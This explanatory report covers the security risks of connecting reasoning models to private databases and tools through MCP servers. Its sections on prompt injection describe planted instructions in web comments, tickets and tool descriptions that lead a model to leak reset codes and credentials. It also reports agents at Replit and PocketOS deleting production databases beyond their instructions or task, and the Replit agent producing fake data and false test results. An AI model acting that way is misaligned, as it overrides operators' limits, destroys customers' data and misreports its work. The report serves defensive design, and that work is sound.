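# Security risks of letting a reasoning model call private tools and databases through user-defined servers

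## What it means to give a model a private tool

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot look up an order, open a file or send a message. It can list the steps, but the user has to carry them out and so becomes the model's hands, as Granados puts it in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026). Tool use removes this manual work. A developer tells the model, in text, which functions are available. The model responds with a request to run one of them, an ordinary program runs it, and the result returns to the model as more text.

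The security questions become serious when the function opens something private, such as a customer database, a company's files or an employee's mailbox. They are harder when the program that runs the function is user-defined, meaning that the user or developer chose or wrote it, rather than the model's provider. The models are mostly reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. They can chain many tool calls in one task, with each result shaping the next call, while the person who set the task may look only at the final answer.

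### The parts, and the messages between them

A tool call involves the model, a host, a server, a tool and the system behind the tool. The host is the application that runs the model and passes messages back and forth, such as a chat program, a code editor or a firm's own support software. A server is the program that offers tools and runs them. Many servers are small programs on a laptop rather than separate machines. A tool is one named function on a server, and it relies on a database, file system or outside service to do the work. Most hosts and servers now communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools.

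The model and the server exchange messages only through the host, which opens a separate connection for each server. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation, and each server should receive only the information it needs and see nothing of other servers. This isolation depends on how well the host is built. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that the host's side of the connection can share information freely with several servers at once, which makes leaks more likely.

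OpenAI's developer guide *MCP servers* contains the records of one complete call. The server is a toy that rolls dice for Dungeons and Dragons, and OpenAI's programming interface (API) acts as the host. The developer's request consists of the server's address and the words "Roll 2d4+1", which means roll two four-sided dice and add one.

1. The host asks the server what tools it has. The API logs the answer as a record named `mcp_list_tools`. It lists one tool, `roll`, with a text description and a schema, a formal list of arguments, which here demands a single string named `diceRollExpression`.
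2. The host puts this list into the context, which is all the text the model has before it at a given moment: instructions, conversation, tool descriptions and tool results. As long as the record stays there, the API does not fetch the list again.
3. The model asks for a call. It outputs the tool's name and the argument "2d4 + 1". The user had typed no spaces, so the model evidently composed the argument and did not copy it. By default the API would now wait for the developer's approval, but the example switches that off.
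4. The host forwards the request, and the server runs it.
5. The server returns "4", and the host adds that to the context. A second record, `mcp_call`, holds the argument and the output side by side. The model then answers the user or asks for another call.

Calls to riskier tools follow the same sequence. One of the sample tools in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs these messages, is `execute_sql`, which takes any query the model writes in SQL, the standard language for databases. The output can be hundreds of customer records. Errors also come back as text, and the specification recommends that hosts show them to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. Text from the server thus enters the context as tool descriptions, results and errors, and text from the context goes to the server as arguments. The specification describes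 tools as "model-controlled" because the model can call them without the user having named them. It recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse a call.

### Local, remote and built-in

A local server runs on the user's computer and can usually read whatever the user's account can read. To set one up, the user gives the host a command to run that starts the server. Researchers at OX Security, a security firm, found a product that ran any operating-system command entered here, even if it didn't start a server, and they traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original MCP code. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*, Anthropic replied that this was not a valid vulnerability because the user has to permit the change. The two sides disagree about who should be responsible for controlling which commands are entered.

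The host reaches a remote server over a network. The company whose service the server gives access to may run it, as the payments firm Stripe does for Stripe accounts, or a third party may run it and relay requests to that company. OpenAI advises developers to prefer servers run by the company itself. It also offers a tunnel that connects a server behind a firm's firewall to OpenAI's products without exposing the server to the public internet. The tunnel keeps strangers from connecting to the server, but the data the server returns may still contain text that strangers wrote.

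OpenAI also built its own connectors for eight services, including Gmail, Dropbox, Google Drive and SharePoint. A call to a connector leaves the same `mcp_call` record as a call to any other server, but OpenAI wrote the connectors and has not verified the servers that developers add by address. It has now deprecated the connectors for models released after 1 September 2026 and directs developers to servers they name themselves, which leaves more of the vetting to the person who adds the server. In ChatGPT, users can also add a server by typing in its address and clicking past a risk warning.

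### From plugins to a common standard

In 2023 OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT and function calling, which lets developers describe functions to the model and run them in their own code. Both worked with only one provider's products, so a firm with several models and data sources could end up writing a connector for every pairing. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 to replace these connectors with one standard. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced support in April. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. By July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers' software was downloading the MCP programming kits more than 400 million times a month, which shows how common the protocol has become but doesn't measure the number of users.

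The revision of 28 July 2026 made the protocol stateless. Previously, a host could open a session with a server, and every later message carried the session's number. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of these sessions first among the major changes. Each request now carries all the protocol information the server needs to handle it. If a server must keep track of something between calls, such as an unfinished database transaction, it gives the model an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) consider this an advantage because the model can see the identifier and reason about it. But the identifier is now also in the context with everything else the model reads. This is one reason the specification advises servers to check the caller's rights on every call and not treat the identifier as proof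 of them.

In the opinion piece *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026), an engineer who builds such systems for companies, argues that the protocol's revision moves security enforcement from the protocol to the developers who use it. Developers already had most of this responsibility. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern*, a security vendor's review of about 300 official servers, notes that the protocol deliberately lets each developer decide how clients prove their identity, where the server keeps its credentials and what privileges it has in the database behind it. The revision tightened the rules for authorization, but the NSA was concerned with a wider set of gaps when it judged in May 2026 that the protocol's spread "has outpaced the development of its security model".

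### A support assistant

In a hypothetical example, a firm that sells subscriptions has a database of 40,000 customers, with their names, addresses, payments and support tickets. Its developers connect a reasoning model to a server they wrote, which has two tools. `run_query` runs a string of SQL on the database. `post_reply` takes a ticket number and some text, and writes the text to that ticket, where the ticket's author can read it. Anyone can open a ticket through a form on the firm's website, even if they aren't a customer.

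An employee tells the assistant to work through the open tickets. The model calls `run_query` to fetch them. One comes from a woman who believes the firm charged her twice in September. The model calls `run_query` again, finds two payments and a refund already on its way, and calls `post_reply` to tell her so. The model made all three calls without human help, and each tool worked as its developers intended.

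The same set-up lets the model read private data, read text from strangers and write to strangers. Each of these abilities would be fairly harmless alone. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers observed that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server". The support assistant, however, gets all three abilities from a single server.

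### Why the model may obey a ticket

Prompt injection is text from someone other than the user or developer that gets the model to follow the instructions it contains. OpenAI's *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations* gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to find a restaurant for a group dinner. While researching, the model reads a comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to a malicious website. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the user's account, because the model can use the access that the user gave it to follow instructions the attacker has posted where it is likely to read them.

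A model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. Software turns the developer's instructions, the employee's request, the tool descriptions and the database rows into a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others. But the same network processes all the tokens, and text from any part can affect what the model writes next. This is necessary because an answer about a customer's payments must depend on the payment data. Giving instructions precedence over data is therefore a learned tendency that is stronger in some models than in others, and no separate mechanism enforces it.

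Databases once had a similar weakness, but programs can now send a query separately from the values to fill into it, so the database treats those values as data even if one contains a command. Widely used language models have no separate channel for data. As the NSA describes the result, downstream software may treat a tool's output as "executable prompts rather than passive content".

Having the model ignore every instruction it finds in data would not help either. A ticket that reads "please send the invoice to my new address" is an instruction from an outsider, and a good support assistant acts on it, perhaps after a check. The firm wants the model to follow only the requests that the ticket's author has a right to make. To do this, the model must judge who the author is and what they are allowed to request, and the ticket seldom contains enough information to decide.

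### Where harm can come from

Harm can come from the model's own error, from an outsider whose text the model reads, from the operator of a server, or from an attacker who reaches the server directly.

The model can cause harm without an attacker. It may leave a condition out of a query and change every customer's record instead of one, or post one customer's address to another's ticket. OpenAI tells users to allow actions that change data only where they are comfortable that ChatGPT might make a mistake. It adds that even a non-malicious server may receive sensitive details from earlier in a conversation, because the model can include them in its queries.

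An outsider can attack a model by writing somewhere it will read, such as the support assistant's ticket form. The security firm Cyata found flaws in Anthropic's own server for Git, the version-control system. An attacker could exploit them without credentials or access to the machine by influencing what the assistant read, such as a project's README file or a web page, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server*. Anthropic released fixes in December 2025. OpenAI's guide lists a malicious request to a customer-support server as its first example of risk. It advises against using any server that could contain untrusted user input, even if one trusts the developer, which would rule out the support assistant if taken literally.

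Whoever writes or runs a server receives the arguments the model sends and supplies the descriptions and results the model reads. In September 2025, the daily bulletin of Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2025), relayed a report of the first malicious MCP server seen in actual use, an email-sending package called `postmark-mcp`. According to BeyondMachines' *First malicious MCP Server discovered, stealing data from AI-Powered email systems*, the package secretly forwarded its users' emails to attackers from version 1.0.16 on. The support assistant's firm wrote its own server, so it avoids this risk until it adds one written by someone else.

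Finally, a server listens for requests, and an attacker may send them directly, without going through the model. In 2025 Trend Micro, a security vendor, found 492 MCP servers that did not authenticate clients or encrypt data. Its follow-up, *Cloud ist das neue Schlachtfeld für MCP-Sicherheit*, reported that the number of exposed servers had nearly tripled within months.

The German web host Mittwald had a server of this sort, which let customers manage their websites from an AI assistant. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the company's statements. The attacker first tested a flaw in the server on 21 October 2026 and exploited it on 27 October. By the time Mittwald noticed on 4 November, the attacker had read the session tokens of customers who used the server. These tokens are credentials that keep a person logged in, and each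 one gave access to the control panel with that customer's rights. Mittwald counted 56 compromised customer projects. It found no stolen passwords, but the attacker didn't need them, because the service checks the password and any second factor only before it issues a token.

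## How the model decides to call a tool and what it sends

A tool call starts as ordinary model output, with a tool's name and its arguments written in a fixed format. Developers train the model on example conversations in which the right continuation is sometimes a call instead of a sentence for the user. They then let the model attempt tasks with tools and reinforce the outputs that led to good results. After this training, the model tends to write a call in contexts similar to those where calls helped.

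The same process that writes the answer also decides whether to call a tool, which tool to call and what to send, so any text in the context can influence these choices. Software can check the form of a call, for example that `post_reply` has a ticket number, but usually no separate program checks whether the task needs the call.

### Calls the task does not need

Whether a model needs a tool depends on what it can do alone. The 2026 paper *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* therefore defines need separately for each model and compares it with whether the model called a tool. The two didn't match in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic queries, depending on the model, and in 30.8% to 41.8% of queries from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Some models mostly called tools they didn't need, while others mostly failed to call tools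 they did need.

An unneeded tool call wastes time and money, and if it goes to a private server, it also sends out arguments and brings records into the context. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found an average of 0.93 calls on simple problems that the models could solve without tools. Models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers used tools 65% more than the open-source models in the comparison. One plausible reason is that this training rewards a correct final answer and often doesn't penalize extra calls.

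A model's internal state seems to contain the information needed to make better decisions about when to call a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a simple classifier that reads this state just before the model starts to answer. Given one question that needs a tool and one that doesn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time across six models, substantially better than the models' own written reasoning about whether they needed a tool. A method built on the classifier cut calls by 38% and lost 1.7% in accuracy, whereas prompts that discouraged unnecessary calls also suppressed necessary ones. For a person checking whether a call was necessary, the written reasoning is therefore a less reliable guide than the internal state.

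A tool can also change an answer without the model calling it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) reports a test of six models on questions they could answer from their own knowledge, with and without a related but unnecessary tool in the context. Adding the tool reduced the share of questions they answered from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope raised the share by up to 45.6 percentage points, but the models then used the tool less when they needed it.

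### How descriptions steer the choice

When several tools could do the job, the model has to choose based on their names, descriptions and argument lists. Nothing in the protocol ensures that a description matches what the tool does. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how much a description's wording affects the model's choice. Each of their test cases had a user's query and the one tool that solves it, and they added a second copy of the tool with an edited description. The copies were otherwise the same, so any difference in use came from the edit or from the order in which the tools were listed.

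The order of the tools alone had a large effect. When two tools had identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never correctly used the second. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran every case in both orders, which gave 516 cases for each edit. The table shows the ratio of each model's correct uses of the edited copy to its correct uses of the original.

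| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the tool the most effective and asks for its use whenever possible | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| Describes the tool as actively maintained | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| Claims the trust of 100,000 users | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| Adds an example of use | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Rewrites the text in a professional tone | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Combines several edits | 12.19 | 11.22 |

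The models solved about as many cases as before, so a user who looked only at the answers would not notice the shift. In a wider test, the assertive sentence worked on all ten models. It worked best on o4-mini, a reasoning model, which correctly used the assertive copy in 87.2% of cases and the original in none. Faghih and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify such preferences, but one strongly affected model is weak evidence for that. Most of the models were also small, with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

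The effect also appeared in a repeat of the experiment, reported in an appendix to *ToolTweak* (2025). Models called a tool with an embellished description up to about 6.5 times as often as the original. When the descriptions were paraphrased neutrally, models called the embellished tool slightly less often than the original.

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on ten groups of five real tools, with 100 queries per group. The tools in each group do the same job, such as weather forecasting. They measured bias as the distance from an even split, ½ Σ|Pᵢ − 1/K|, where K is the number of tools and Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to tool i. An even split scores 0, and a model that always picks the same one of five tools scores 0.8. They calculated this distance for both the tools and their positions in the list, then averaged the two. The models scored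 between 0.25 and 0.38, so roughly 25% to 38% of the choices would have to move to make the split even.

The best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the meaning of the query. Promotional wording had little consistent influence, which seems to contradict the results of Faghih and colleagues. But Blankenstein and colleagues looked for correlations among 50 existing tools that differed in many ways, whereas Faghih and colleagues changed one sentence and held everything else constant. An assertive phrase can determine the choice between near-identical tools but have little effect when one description fits the query much better. When Blankenstein and colleagues swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in each group, Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices shifted by an average of 0.34 on the same scale.

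Some of the preference comes from training. Blankenstein and colleagues further trained a small model on text full of one tool's documentation, and that tool's share of selections rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. The person connecting a server can't detect such a preference by reading the tool descriptions.

None of these descriptions needed a hidden command or a false claim about the tool. If a firm connects two servers with overlapping tools, an honest line of marketing could determine which company receives its customers' data. Operators who write deceptive descriptions have many more ways to influence which tool the model calls.

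With deferred loading, the model first decides whether to use a server based on even less text. A server may have dozens of tools, and their descriptions take up context on every turn. To keep irrelevant tools out of the context, OpenAI lets a developer set `defer_loading`, so that the model initially sees only the server's label and description. The model uses these to decide when to search the server, and individual tool definitions enter the context only when it needs them. In OpenAI's example, the developer writes the label and description in the request, so the developer's wording guides the decision to search, and the server's wording then guides the choice of tool. Because the definitions load later, someone who inspects the context at the start of a task won't see the tool descriptions the model will later read.

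### What goes into the arguments

After choosing a tool, the model fills in its arguments. In another of OpenAI's examples, the user asks what is on their Google Calendar for today. The model calls `search_events` with the start and end of the day and a limit of 50 results, and leaves the other four fields empty. This call is narrow, but the user specified only the day, and a call requesting a whole year of appointments would have been equally valid.

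Free-text fields can carry much more. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B 20 everyday tasks containing personal information, and marked in advance which details each tool needed. Between 81% and 88% of calls included at least one private detail that the tool didn't need. For a weather forecast near a cardiology appointment, the call included the full street address and a note about the appointment, although the city would have been enough. When a user asked for an email to a manager about a day off, all three models wrote that the user had suffered severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs.

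Explicit instructions to protect privacy reduced the share to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude, but only to 76% for Llama. The test is small, and newer models have since replaced all three, but it shows that the problem can occur without an attacker or a faulty tool. Li and Xu also built a program that removes unneeded details, or makes them less specific, before a call leaves the host. This cut their measure of privacy cost by 81% to 92% and left the calls valid, so most of the exposed detail was unnecessary for the task.

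The server influences what the model sends because it defines the fields. OpenAI warns that a server may request data that the developer would not be comfortable sharing with its operator. A field named `customer_background` can prompt the model to send a paragraph about the customer, even if the operator added the field only to improve the server's results.

The support assistant from the previous section shows how private fields get into arguments. Suppose the woman who believes the firm charged her twice in September writes in Portuguese, and the firm has added a translation tool run by another company. The calls might look like this:

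| Call | What the model puts in the arguments | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| `run_query` | A request for all columns of all open tickets | The firm's server and database |
| `translate` | The full ticket, including her name, email address and the phone number in her signature | The translation company |
| `run_query` | Her email address and the dates of the payments to find | The firm's server and database, and any log of queries |
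| `post_reply` | The ticket number, her name, both amounts and the date of the refund | The ticket's author |

The first call sends no private data, but its result puts the names and messages of everyone with an open ticket into the context. The model could then copy any of them into the arguments of a later call. The translation company needed the complaint but also received her contact details. If the third call requests every column of the payment records, her postal address also enters the context and may appear in the reply. The reply is appropriate only if the ticket's author is the customer, and none of the four calls checks this.

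### Private facts in outgoing queries

Research tasks make such leaks more likely because the model often uses a fact from one source as a search term in the next. The operator of the second source then learns something about the first. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,001 chains of questions, most of which required a model to alternate between a company's private documents and the web.

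In one example, a model searches the web twice for how much the online traffic of a company called Lee's Market grew in 2020, then finds the figure, 15%, in a private document. The next question is about a different subject but includes 15% as a clue, so the model searches for that number. None of these searches looks revealing on its own, but an observer who sees all three can conclude that the company's online traffic grew 15%.

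Gurung and colleagues gave a second language model only the web queries and had it infer private facts about the company. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote the queries, the second model recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of chains. Instructing Qwen to avoid leaks lowered this to 25.5%, mainly because it searched less. Training Qwen only to solve the task raised its success from 48.7% to 59.3% of chains but also raised leakage to 51.8%. The trained model sent about twice as many web queries, and each gave the second model more information.

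When Gurung and colleagues also penalised leakage during training, it fell to 6.5%, while success stayed at 58.1%. The model still searched more than the original, but it named the company in 16.8% of queries instead of 42.9%. It could therefore avoid much of the leakage and still do the task. The absolute rates are less certain because the company documents were synthetic, the observer saw every query in order, and a stronger model in the observer's role found considerably more leaks in the same queries.

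Security researcher Johann Rehberger looked for the same kind of leak in ChatGPT's deep research, a mode in which the model often searches and reads for more than ten minutes without supervision. He describes the test in Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*. Users could add their own MCP servers, but OpenAI accepted only servers with exactly two tools, `search` and `fetch`, and rejected Rehberger's first attempt for breaking this rule. The restriction kept the model from deleting or changing data through a custom server, but data could still leak because the server's operator reads the search queries the model writes.

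Rehberger wrote a server called Remote Matrix that followed the rule and logged everything it received. He connected it and Linear, a ticket tracker for software teams, to ChatGPT and requested a table of all open issues with their status. ChatGPT replied with a plan and a question about whether to search both sources.

Rehberger had planted instructions in Linear tickets and in the description of his own tool to make a leak more likely. One instruction made the model write its queries like a caveman, so the log showed that the planted text was working. The log also contained sensitive information from the tickets. In one query, the model had combined production service details and credentials from several tickets. An old ticket from Rehberger's test of another product, which he had not meant to include in the experiment, also contained instructions, and ChatGPT started looking for a way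 to post a message on Slack.

Rehberger played the attacker himself in the leak he recorded. He bases his claim that data can cross between sources without an attacker on the product's design, which lets the model use anything it has read to query any connected tool. OpenAI's documentation, which he quotes, supports this claim by stating that ChatGPT can use information from connected sources to inform its web searches. *MosaicLeaks* provides measurements of leaks without an attacker, though on other models. In Embrace The Red, Rehberger advises against connecting a sensitive source and an untrusted one in the same research task.

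### Damage over a chain of calls

Because each result shapes the next call, a mistaken assumption can carry through the rest of a long task. If the model wrongly concludes that it is working on a test copy of a database, a command to delete the data may look like a reasonable next step.

In the best-known case, from July 2025, technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may make changes. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry, the agent reportedly deleted the live production database despite the freeze and repeated instructions, and produced fake data and false test results. It told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but Fortune (2025) reported that he then did.

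Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the agent had deleted production data, and wrote that this "should never be possible". The details of the instructions and the fake data come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, in the same way as any other text, so it is poor evidence of the cause. The set-up explains more, because the freeze was an instruction in the conversation and the agent's connection to the database still accepted deletions. Replit responded by separating development databases from production databases and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

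In April 2026, a newer model went more clearly beyond its assigned task. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms. On 24 April, the agent ran into a credentials problem while working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* recounts that the agent attempted its own fix, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It used an access token that PocketOS had intended for a limited purpose but that gave access to much more of the company's account with Railway, its cloud provider.

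The agent used this token to send one request to delete a storage volume that held the production database and its backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that this took nine seconds. It also reports that, according to Crane, rental firms lost reservations and could not find records of customers who had come to collect cars. In a post copied on Readwise, Crane wrote that the most recent backup he could recover was three months old.

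Railway's response supports part of this account. In a post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab acknowledged that the database belonged to a Railway customer and reproduced the deletion command. Railway also explained that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, while one made through its API took effect at once. It has since given both the same delay, and it recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware. Crane is still the source for what the agent was working on and why it used that token, so the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry describes the model's role as reported.

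Later reports offer weaker evidence. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), published on a Russian security site in July 2026, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. This is a single press account. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells security products for AI agents, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. The count cannot show how often such damage happens without a figure for the tasks that ended well.

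## Whose permissions the tool uses

The agents at Replit and PocketOS could delete production data because the credentials they used permitted it. A credential is anything a program presents to show what it may do, such as a password, a key or an access token. In an ordinary tool call, the server adds the credential when it contacts the database, and the model doesn't handle it. The database checks the credential and the command but has no access to the conversation, so an instruction such as Lemkin's code freeze doesn't change what the database allows.

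The credential therefore limits what a call can do. A model that works as intended will usually use far less access than the credential allows, but a mistaken or manipulated model can use all of it.

Remote set-ups usually involve two credentials. The host presents one to the server, and the server presents another to the database or outside service behind it. Either can be too weak even when the other is sound. For example, a server may check every caller's login but connect to the database with full access, or it may use a narrow database account but accept calls from anyone on the internet. A local server already has the rights of the user's account and often has no login. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the specification's section on access rights, tells local servers to take any further credentials from their environment, the settings they receive at start-up.

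### Three ways into the customer database

The support assistant's server needs access to the database of 40,000 customers. The quickest way for the developers to provide it is to create one shared administrator key and paste it into the server's configuration. The key grants read and write access to every table, and the server uses it for every employee's requests. Because `run_query` accepts any SQL, a single call could return or delete all the customer records.

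The developers could instead create a service account, which belongs to the server rather than to a person, and give it only the rights that support work needs. It might be able to read names, email addresses, payments and tickets, and add replies, but not see postal addresses or delete anything. It would still be able to read these details for all 40,000 customers, because any of them might open a ticket and the server uses the same account whoever is on duty.

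In the third arrangement, each employee logs in and the server acts with that employee's rights. Suppose the employee on duty has tickets from 25 customers. If the database also applies row-level security, which limits the rows each user can read, the assistant can read only those 25 customers' records.

| Arrangement | Customers a call can read about | Changes a call can make | Name in the database's log |
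|---|---|---|---|
| Shared administrator key | 40,000 | Any, including deletion of whole tables | The administrator |
| Limited service account | 40,000, without postal addresses | New replies | The server |
| Token for each user, with row-level security | 25 | New replies to those customers' tickets | The employee |

If a ticket contains an instruction that gets the model to collect every record it can, the third arrangement reduces the loss by a factor of 1,600. The model is no harder to trick, and the 25 customers remain exposed. An attacker could reach more customers by sending more tickets as assignments change, but would have to succeed each time, and the firm would have more chances to notice.

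Per-user access takes more work, because every employee needs an account and someone must keep the assignments current. It can also produce wrong answers, because row-level security normally leaves out forbidden rows without reporting an error. If the employee asks how many customers paid twice in September, the model counts only among that employee's 25 customers and may present the result as the figure for the whole firm.

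### Roles and row-level security

A database role is an account inside the database with its own permissions. An administrator can let a role read the `customers` table, or only some of its columns, but not change the data. The database checks these permissions whenever it receives a command, so if the role may not delete rows, a deletion fails however the model words it. A read-only mode in the server's own code is weaker protection, and some of these modes have failed.

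Row-level security can limit a user to particular customers, which permissions on tables and columns can't do. It works by attaching a condition to the table. In a PostgreSQL database, the firm's developers could write a policy that shows a row in `customers` only if the `assignments` table links that customer to the current user. When the model requests every row, the database applies the condition and returns 25 of the 40,000 rows, however the query is worded.

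The policy covers only the table the developers attach it to. If they protect `customers` but forget `payments`, the model can still read everyone's payments. The employee's role must also lack permission to edit `assignments`, or the model could assign more customers to her and then read their records. PostgreSQL exempts administrators and, by default, a table's owner from these policies, so they don't restrict a server that connects with an administrator key. A 2025 demonstration on the database service Supabase reached private data this way.

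The database also needs a reliable way to identify the current user. Many applications keep a few connections open under one account and set a variable to the employee's number before each query. This is reasonable if the developers wrote all the queries. But with `run_query`, the model writes the SQL and could include a command that sets the variable to another employee's number. The server can avoid this by logging in to the database under the employee's own role. Alternatively, the developers could replace `run_query` with narrower tools whose SQL they write in advance, so the model supplies only values such as a ticket number.

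### What an access token contains

The server can apply an employee's rights only if it knows which employee is calling. She could give the host her password, but the host could then do everything she can, and she would have to change the password to stop it. With OAuth, she instead grants the host a limited access token. Model Context Protocol sets out the procedure for remote servers:

1. The host sends the server a request without a token. The server refuses it and tells the host where to find its authorization server, the service that handles logins and issues tokens.
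2. The host opens a login page in the employee's browser. Its request names the server it wants to reach and the permissions it wants. It also includes a value computed from a one-time secret that the host keeps.
3. The employee logs in and approves. The authorization server sends her browser back to the host with a short code.
4. The host exchanges the code for an access token and reveals the one-time secret. Someone who intercepted only the code could not make this exchange.
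5. The host attaches the token to every request, in a header separate from the arguments the model writes. The server must check the token before it acts.

The permissions in the second step are called scopes. A scope is a label such as `files:read`, which the authorization server links to the token. If the model later calls a tool that changes a file, the tool's server can refuse and name the missing scope, `files:write`. The host then requests a new token with both the old scopes and the new one. This preserves earlier permissions during a task, but the token can become steadily more powerful.

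Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes because anyone who finds a broad token, for example in a log, can use everything it gives access to. But if a server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the host requests every scope the server lists. The document's rationale is that a general-purpose host can't determine which scopes matter, so the user and the authorization server should decide. In practice, an employee who wants to get on with her work must first review a list of permissions in a browser window.

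Scopes usually describe a type of access and don't identify individual records. A token with the scope `customers:read` could open all 40,000 records if the server checked nothing else. *Security Best Practices* lists treating a token's scopes as sufficient, with no authorization logic on the server, as a common mistake. In the support assistant, the scope would let the employee use the customer tool, and row-level security would then limit the tool to her 25 customers.

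A token's audience is the server meant to accept it. The audience matters because most access tokens work for whoever holds them. Suppose the employee also connects the translation company's server, which accepts tokens from the same login service as the support server. The translation company receives a token with each request and could try it on the support server. If the token names the translation server as its audience, the support server must reject it.

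To get such a token, the host puts the server's address in a field called `resource`. The specification requires hosts to send this field even if the authorization server ignores it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that the field ties a token to its audience only when the authorization server supports it. The server receiving a token must still verify that the token was issued for it, so it can't safely accept a token if it has no way to check.

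### The confused deputy

Many MCP servers provide access to another company's service. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 81 of 119 testable OAuth servers worked this way. Such a server can become a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them. A model that obeys a malicious ticket is also a confused deputy, but *Security Best Practices* describes an attack that doesn't involve a model.

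Take a server that gives hosts access to an online storage service. The storage company knows the server by one fixed client ID, which is the same for all its users. Hosts, on the other hand, can register with the server automatically and receive their own IDs. This automatic process is called dynamic client registration. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. An employee connects her usual host. The storage company asks whether the server may use her files, and she agrees. Its website leaves a cookie in her browser that records her consent for the server's client ID.
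2. The attacker registers a program with the server and gives the attacker's own website as the address to which the server should send codes.
3. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts a login for this program.
4. When she clicks it, the storage company's website finds the cookie and skips the consent page, because the request carries the same client ID as before.
5. The storage company sends a code to the server. The server exchanges it for access to her files and then creates its own code for the program that started the login.
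6. The server sends that second code to the attacker's website. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now use the server as if they were the employee.

The employee agreed to let the server use her files, but the storage company had no way to know which program would be using the server. The attack depends on the fixed client ID, automatic registration, the consent cookie and the server's failure to request consent itself. The specification removes the last condition by requiring the server to show its own consent page for each newly registered program before contacting the storage company. According to *Security Best Practices*, the page must name the program, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the code.

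The server must also tie the login to the employee's browser with a random value and check that value when the storage company replies. It must not set the value until she approves, since an attacker could otherwise create a link that skips the consent page. These rules give her a chance to refuse, but she may still approve a program whose registered name looks familiar.

### Token passthrough

A server that provides access to a storage service needs a token for that service. Its developers could save work by having the host send a storage token, which the server forwards unchanged. The Model Context Protocol forbids this practice, called token passthrough. A server may accept only tokens issued for its own use and may not pass on a token it received from a host.

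Suppose an attacker finds an employee's storage token in the log of an unrelated application. An MCP server that practises passthrough would accept the token and fetch her files for the attacker, whereas one that checks the audience would reject it. The storage company would receive the requests from the server, so its log could mislead investigators about where they originated. The MCP server may not be able to identify the caller either, because only the storage company can interpret some of its tokens.

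Passthrough can also leave a token unchecked, because the storage company may assume that the server has checked it while the server relies on the storage company to do so. Request limits may stop working if they depend on knowing which program is calling. *Security Best Practices* adds that even a server that only forwards requests today may need its own controls later, and these are easier to add if it has used separate tokens from the start.

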